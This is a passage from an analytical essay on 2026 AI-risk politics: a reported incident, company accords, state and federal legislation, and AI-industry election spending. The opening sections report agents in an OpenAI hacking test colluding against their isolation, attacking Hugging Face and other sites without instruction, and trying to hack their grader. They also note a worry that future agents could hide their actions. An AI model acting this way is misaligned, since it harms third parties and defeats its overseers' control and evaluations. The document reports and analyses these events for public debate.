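METR investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them.

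Other companies had similar failures. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counts four incidents at Anthropic and one at Meta. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests in its first three cases, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use worldwide.

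Pessimists had predicted for years that a capable machine would take harmful steps nobody had asked for if those steps helped it reach its goal, and OpenAI's agents took such steps. The agents' self-sacrifice also fits the prediction. In Omohundro's argument, a machine protects itself only because that usually serves its goal, so it has no reason to save itself when the group's survival serves that goal better. Optimists who had relied on AI being under human control, as Andreessen did in 2023, now have to explain a counterexample.

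The attack is weaker evidence about what AI would do in ordinary use. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he wasn't very surprised by it. If you remove a persistent model's safeguards, run a thousand copies and give them a very hard task, he said, some will do strange things. He also pointed out that OpenAI had told the model to hack.

Critics who focus on present harms can also claim some vindication. They had long said that AI companies were careless and that outsiders could not check on them. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were behind it. Anthropic's badly configured tests were ordinary negligence, of a kind regulators deal with in other industries.

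Optimists could reply that people did find and contain the agents, as Yann LeCun would have expected. The attack hurt nobody and, as Amodei accepts, did very little economic damage. But OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended, and a more capable group of agents could have done a lot in that time.

None of this shows that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The attack supports the fourth of Bostrom's five steps, about machines gathering resources and protecting themselves or their plans, and it shows that engineers can fail to control what a system pursues. It provides no evidence that AI will improve itself far beyond human ability, or that a system with a bad goal could overcome everyone who tried to stop it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though she had no scale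 for measuring that distance. Lambert thought it was a small step from hacking a company to hacking a bank, but "a very, very big jump" from there to extinction.

News of the attack, like the answer to a crux, could widen the gap between the camps by moving a worried person much further than a sceptic. If it doubled the odds of catastrophe in both people's eyes, someone who had put the probability at 10% would raise it to about 18%, while someone who had put it at 1% would raise it only to about 2%. An early failure that does little damage might reduce the risk if it frightens companies and governments into acting. Cotra worried that there might not be another warning this clear, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could conceal the problem.

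### A resignation, an essay and an accord

On 4 September the legislators behind three state laws on AI safety called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wanted the leading companies to agree to slow down until safety research caught up. This request is a problem for anyone who worries about concentrated power, because a few large firms that agree to limit what they develop could easily become a cartel.

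Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days, and its reporter complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

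Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared it would have to, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify going faster.

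Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon shocked the computer scientist Cal Newport more than the resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That forecast shows that insiders can be badly wrong about what comes next, even though they know more about unreleased models than anyone else.

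On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, when it began helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It should be possible to tell by September 2027 whether AI has acquired that ability, but the absence of such a disaster would not necessarily prove him wrong, because one company's precautions could have prevented it.

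Amodei had opposed the idea of a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so in his view researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
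2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on its speed hard to enforce. The 2023 pause letter, which covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", had the same problem.

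Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks the first step. Amodei had pointed to banks, where supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. Karpf replies that banks accept them because the government requires it and can punish a bank that doesn't cooperate. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he expects many would end up applying for jobs there. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron, as a warning. His objection to voluntary access is sound. However, Amodei also asked governments to make the other companies follow Anthropic's example, so it's unfair to suggest that he wanted only self-regulation.

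The American government was not interested in slowing down. Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", according to the Irish Times. On 14 September, speaking over a loudspeaker at a conference, he agreed with Jensen Huang that there should be no slowdown. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. China was not receptive either. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

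Vice-President JD Vance told the companies that if they thought they had built Frankenstein's monster, they should stop. Amodei answered in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can make the risks very small. He and pessimists such as Soares disagree mostly about that last claim.

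On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

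The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The official reason, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), was to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Pessimists use the term for the machine they fear, but in American government documents it could now also refer to a chatbot that helps people find public services.

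### The charge of distraction returns

Timnit Gebru repeated her criticism two days after the signing. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says Musk, Altman and Amodei market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they want to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

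The accord is good evidence for her complaint about self-regulation, since the companies promised to supervise themselves and the government praised them for it. Her contrast between powerful systems and faulty ones is less convincing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both. They were able to hack into another company's systems, and they did it without instructions.

Prospect's essay is more concerned with who gets to speak, and argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by presenting their staff as geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for ordinary people to understand. Emily Bender complains in it that the press treats industry figures as experts whether they promote AI or fear it, and either ignores its critics or confines them to the role of sceptic. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that rules built around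 a fantasy of the future make us "lose sight of where the real power lies".

Coxon became famous quickly, which supports Bender's point, because he was a junior researcher and much of what he said had been in print since 2014. But he had worked inside both companies, so he knew things his critics didn't. The writer Jasmine Sun suggested another reason for the new interest among editors she had talked to. She recalled on ChinaTalk that they had long dismissed AI safety as speculation, and she thought they changed their minds because OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company.

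The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about disobedient AI helps people avoid thinking about obedient AI. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Lavender drew up lists of people to kill, and that the army often bombed them at night in homes full of relatives. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's account is right, the harm came from people using the system as they intended, and alignment research would not have prevented it.

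Whether fear of rogue agents reduced attention to such harms is a separate question, and the experiments of 2024 had found no such effect on readers. Events in September suggest that politicians can worry about several things at once. In the week after Amodei's essay, Bernie Sanders appeared at a conference with the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. According to The Irish Times, Sanders spoke about lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and elections, then about the danger of losing control. Sun thought that anger over data centres had merged with alarm about rogue agents, and that each strengthened the other.

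The accord, however, supports the charge of distraction. Its four layers deal with hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get out of control, but not with discrimination, labour or surveillance. But it didn't give pessimists a slowdown or a law either, so it is hard to blame their warnings for everything it lacks. The Trump administration had shown little interest in regulating AI companies on any subject.

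### What the July letters leave out

Truthout makes a more specific, checkable accusation. It argues that the two letters seem opposed but leave the ownership of AI untouched. On this view, both assume that AI development will continue, that public institutions will fund and use it, and that corporate power will remain as it is. The table compares the texts with the subjects Truthout finds missing.

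| Subject | Open Weights | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns AI | Customers should own the value they create with it. Nothing on who owns data centres | Nothing |
| Concentrated power | Warns against leaving technology "in the hands of a few providers" | Nothing |
| Surveillance and war | Mentions the military only as a user of open-source software | Nothing |
| Work and inequality | Competition will spread the benefits. Nothing on jobs or working conditions | Nothing |
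| The public's right to set limits | Opposes premature restrictions | "Society at large" may need to buy time |

Truthout is right about ownership, since neither letter proposes to change who owns the models, chips or data centres. Neither mentions the workers who label data. But Truthout is wrong to suggest that nobody raised concentrated power, since that is one of the main arguments in Microsoft's letter. Its signatories object to a few companies controlling access to models, but not to a few companies owning the hardware. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could all sign without giving anything up, because customers who run open models still need chips and often rent them.

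The accusation fits the employees' letter less well. They didn't ask public institutions to buy AI or pay for building it, and they raised the possibility of slowing it down, so they weren't taking steady progress for granted. The letter is only 150 words long and makes a single request, so its silence about ownership doesn't mean that all 1,134 signatories were content with who owns AI. Truthout makes a stronger point about a problem the letter doesn't address. If governments build tools for controlling the pace of AI, they will need advice from people who understand the most advanced models, and most of those people work for the companies concerned.

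### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt," but many people assumed that it was. Newport calls it "doom trolling" when companies frighten people about AI to convince investors that it is powerful. Bender had made the same argument in 2023. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* put the expected valuation at about $2 trillion.

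On 15 October Alexander distinguished three versions of this theory, in which the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out competitors. He considered all three clearly false and gave three replies.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, citing the AI Impacts survey, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also lists people who left at a cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

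This reply refutes the idea that companies invented the fear. Field's small 2025 survey even found that people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. Some of Alexander's examples, though, are less clear-cut than he suggests. He says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023. According to Axios, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he might gain if frightening stories raised its value. Money seems an unlikely motive, however, because he could have had his Anthropic shares by keeping quiet for two more months.

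Alexander's second reply is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in the conversation with Yudkowsky about strategy. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race and hoped laboratories would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei's 2026 plan is recognisably the same idea, so he can't have made it up to help sell shares.

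That is strong evidence of sincerity, and the emails Altman and Musk exchanged in 2015 support it. But Alexander's own story shows that sincere fear may have little effect on what a company does. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander writes that Amodei's faction argued for safety and usually lost to Brockman's. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but writes that at Anthropic Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

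The third reply is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. This has some merit, because a company that tells people its product might kill them invites regulation and loses customers' trust. The share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to a Pew poll that The Nation cites. OpenAI's behaviour after the attacks also doesn't look like advertising. It acknowledged the attack on the German wiki after Reuters had reported it. It confirmed the one on RubyGems after outside researchers had found it, and called the agents' actions there "benign". A company that wanted to profit from seeming dangerous would have announced the attacks first and made them sound worse.

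Even so, this is the weakest of the three replies. Companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one might not be foolish if voters hear that AI is dangerous while investors hear that it is powerful. The two companies raised enormous sums during years of such warnings. The Nation fairly concludes that the warnings don't seem to have hurt the companies with investors, but that it isn't clear the warnings helped.

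The theory about shutting out competitors holds up best because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That condition is partly common sense, since rivals would hardly agree to a plan that made them lose their position. It also means a company near the front can call for a slowdown and expect to stay there. Sacks and Gebru agree on almost nothing else, but both describe this as regulatory capture. Who would gain depends on the details of the rules.

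A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its leaders' beliefs. By that measure the record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents, according to PBS, and OpenAI postponed its share sale until 2027 after Altman cited safety concerns. Anthropic let in outside evaluators, but it can presumably send them away. In December Mowshowitz, who is on the pessimists' side, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety, and that the example was woefully inadequate. He and Karpf want very different policies, but neither thinks Amodei's good intentions are enough.

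None of this settles whether the warnings are true, because a company can issue a correct warning for self-interested reasons.

### When one danger belongs to both camps

Some writers on the left think the attack should end the argument over which dangers deserve attention. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* criticises progressives who dismissed AI risk as hype. The article argues that agents could do great damage without going rogue, because criminals could direct a similar swarm at government websites or the equipment that controls water-treatment plants. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy still has good reason to want companies to secure their agents and answer for the damage those agents cause.

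This argument is persuasive for agent swarms, because they have already harmed companies and pessimists fear the same harm on a larger scale. Many remedies serve both concerns, including independent investigations, a duty to report incidents, and liability for victims' losses. Gebru wants companies to be liable under existing laws, and a court could make OpenAI pay for an attack by its agents without deciding whether they were superintelligent.

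Autonomous weapons also belong on both lists, but the overlap is smaller. The Nation's article on Gaza accepts that researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and calls for AI companies to be nationalised and for an international system to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as with nuclear weapons. Pessimists could support much of that, since a machine that seized control of automated weapons would be far harder to stop. But they fear weapons that stop obeying orders, while the article is about people killed by weapons that obey them. More reliable models would reassure pessimists, but governments would still need rules on who may order a strike and who answers for it.

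## 2024 to December 2026: the camps in lawmaking and elections

Pessimists made their first serious attempt to pass a law in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

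The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. (Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that many operations.) It also covered models made by adapting a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. The aim was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

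Some of the bill's other measures should have appealed to people who worry about corporate power. It would have protected whistleblowers and started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups and a modest version of the public option Schneier and Sanders had proposed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI employees, replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. Elon Musk backed the bill, though he said it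 was a tough call.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one, and that a large one might do only harmless work.

### Would safety rules protect the large companies?

The economic argument about regulatory capture starts with the costs of obeying a law that are the same for companies of any size. In an invented example, a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $50 million, so the small company may give up. If the large company sees a 10% chance that the law will keep out a rival who would have taken $200 million a year from its profits, the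 law is worth $20 million a year to it, which is more than the $5 million it costs. The large company should therefore support the law, even if it thinks the law does nothing for safety.

SB 1047's threshold would have changed this calculation. A company with revenue of $50 million can't usually spend $100 million on training a model, so the law would have cost it nothing directly. The burden would have been heaviest for well-funded challengers just above the threshold, because $5 million is 5% of a $100 million training run but only 0.5% for a developer spending $1 billion. Start-ups had a better objection, since many of them built their products on open-weight models from companies like Meta. If Meta had stopped publishing its models for fear of lawsuits, those start-ups would have been harmed even though the law didn't cover them.

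The large developers mostly didn't behave as the theory predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even though they could have afforded to comply. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, which fits the theory because the firm invests in start-ups. Anthropic is a mixed case. It asked for amendments, and legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

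This is good evidence against the claim that AI companies in general promote safety laws to keep out competitors, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that they try to shape whatever laws they are going to get. A company could want licences it helped design and still fight a law that exposed it to lawsuits, because the cost of lawsuits, unlike that of paperwork, grows with the damage its products can do.

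Later bills went further to spare small companies. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It relies on disclosure and leaves out the yearly audits in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill from 2026, used the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

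Critics still allege regulatory capture despite these changes. An opinion article in Dossier accuses both effective altruists and Anthropic of wanting to install "permanent gatekeepers" who would shut out open-source developers and small companies. It accepts that most of them sincerely fear AI, but it doesn't name a bill or clause that would shut out these competitors. The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 might have done so if only a few companies could get one. A duty to publish a safety plan is much less likely to shut them out if it applies only to companies with revenue of more than half a billion dollars.

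### One national rule or fifty

Since 2025 the main legislative dispute has been over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

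The White House opposed even Republican bills. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate, calling HB 286 "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he had campaigned openly against the AI industry's political money.

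The industry also argues that complying with many different state laws is expensive. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said in December that inconsistent state requirements weigh most on small businesses. If adapting to one state's law costs $50,000, adapting to twenty different laws costs $1 million, which is a far larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. This is a reasonable objection to laws that apply to everyone, such as conflicting rules on checking users' ages, but a weak one to laws like SB 53, which largely exempt small companies. His group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's own economist expects from faster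 adoption of AI.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in the House that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from placing new duties on these developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep their rules for organisations that use AI, protections for children and rules on what the state buys.

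The bill would have overridden state laws on the subjects that pessimists care about most and left many laws on present harms in place, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction claim would lead us to expect. Present-harms critics could still object that it shielded the developers, who hold much of the power. Both groups resisted pre-emption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns on privacy and civil liberties, has contested every federal attempt at it since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

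On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they had wanted Congress to prevent.

### Two networks of AI money

Pre-emption was also the main issue for the two largest groups that spent AI money on the 2026 elections. Both are networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and a related non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

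Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 and copied a network that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its opponents. Public First started a few months later to counter it and supports stricter rules. The table uses figures from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit published a few days after the vote on 3 November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
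|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Other published totals are lower, mostly because they count different things. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, using Federal Election Commission data, reports that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it had just over $20 million left, so it must have spent roughly $60 million in total. The spending beyond the $37.3 million presumably includes staff and contests outside Congress, such as the $2 million it spent on the race for governor of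 Florida. Stan's total for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races is $79 million, far less than the two networks' combined $117 million, probably for similar reasons. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* gives a still smaller figure, but it relies on third-quarter filings and leaves out non-profits that hide their donors.

Four people gave about 93% of the money the Leading the Future network raised. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million between them.

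Public First's non-profit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's (2026) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gifts on elections. The gifts can still increase campaign spending, because the non-profit can use them to pay for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

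The two networks are evidence against one version of the capture theory. If strict rules for advanced developers mainly protected the leading companies, the president of OpenAI should have welcomed them as much as Anthropic did, but he funded the opposing network. However, neither network's declared aims include changing who owns the models or the data centres, so neither offered anything to voters who wanted that change.

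### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan district and was far from leading the race when Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attention helped him. By March, the networks' own polls differed widely. Public First's had him narrowly ahead with 20% of the vote, and Leading the Future's had him well behind with 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

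Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Estimates of what AI groups spent on the race range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). Spending against Bores was about $8 million in every count, but spending in support of him was about $13 million in Sledge's, $15 million in NDTV Profit's and $19 million in Fortune's. Fortune's figure seems to include safety groups outside the Public First network.

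More AI money supported the candidate who wanted to regulate AI than opposed him. The common description of the race, that AI billionaires bought his defeat, leaves this out. It isn't clear that either side's money decided the result. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and in his victory speech he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future lost considerable support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. The same month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

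### What 41 wins out of 48 can show

Leading the Future's high win rate is weak evidence that its money changed results, because many of its candidates might have won anyway. Suppose, as an illustration, that it backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each had a 40% chance. If its money had no effect, 38.8 + 3.2 = 42 of them would win on average, close to the 41 winners it had when NDTV Profit's article appeared.

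Most of its general-election money went to safe seats, according to Stan. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The trackers sort races by independent ratings. For example, in *Election results* on Citation Needed's site, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning to one party.

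Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two of its committees spent about $5 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans it backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, kept his seat in Florida.

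These defeats don't prove that the money was useless or that AI caused them, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Public First's Republicans suffered too, which is one reason its win rate is lower. Measuring what either network achieved would require comparing its candidates' results with those of similar candidates it didn't support.

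A network may also back safe candidates to earn the winners' gratitude, or to make their colleagues afraid of being targeted as Bores was. But the candidates the network supported haven't always agreed with it. Byron Donalds, the Republican it backed for governor of Florida, ended up favouring state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received over $1 million in support, called for federal guardrails.

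Voters often couldn't tell from the advertising that AI was at stake. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement mentioned investment in technology only as a way to "defeat China". Advertisements like this one divert attention from corporate power more directly than talk of extinction may, because they leave out what their backers want.

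### Data centres and billionaires

Many candidates campaigned on corporate power. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the technology companies and counts a wide range of messages, so it may overstate the increase, but the increase is probably real. The most common advertisements linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Others warned about the dangers of AI.

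In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had said the state would be the centre of AI development. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent for supporting tax breaks for data centres, and won. Local ballot measures to limit data centres or related development passed in 40 of 41 places.

Musk was a bigger target than either AI network. He spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times the total the two networks say they spent. Brown and Hinojosa's voters therefore had reasons other than AI regulation, or only loosely tied to it, to resent technology billionaires.

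Poll results appear to conflict on how much AI affected people's votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026) describes this result and the ballot measures in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

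The two findings are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one can be the main reason for her vote. For most people that was an issue such as prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise found that data centres mattered a great deal to over half of voters without being their top issue. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on industries including AI companies, data centres, health insurers and drug companies. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

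### Did one worry cause the other?

Fear of catastrophe and anger at AI companies were both prominent in the autumn of 2026, and politicians combined them. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said after winning re-election, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, wanted Congress to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Both politicians turned the warnings of extinction into a complaint about the people who issue them. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the distraction claim, that such warnings make the public forget who is in charge.

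It's much harder to show that the warnings caused the anger. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a discussion after the election that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. He may well be right, but he cited no measurements.

The order of events suggests that the anger had other sources. In November 2025, Democrats were already winning elections with promises to limit AI and make companies pay for their own electricity. That was eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and ten before Jacob Coxon resigned, so those events could have strengthened the backlash but can't have started it. Warnings about extinction had been in the news since 2023, though, and might have contributed.

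People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centres, and these don't depend on a view about superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general.

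The survey also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. It describes this as an association. Opposition to data centres may have moved some people towards the Democrats, but people who were already turning against Trump may also have turned against data centres because he kept praising them.

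A third possibility is that something else increased both worries. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that "the world was spinning faster" and was slipping out of their control. Someone who felt that way might believe warnings of extinction and resent billionaires without either attitude having caused the other. Exit polls can't separate these explanations because each voter answers only once, but surveys of the same people before and after the summer's attacks could help.

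### The next Congress

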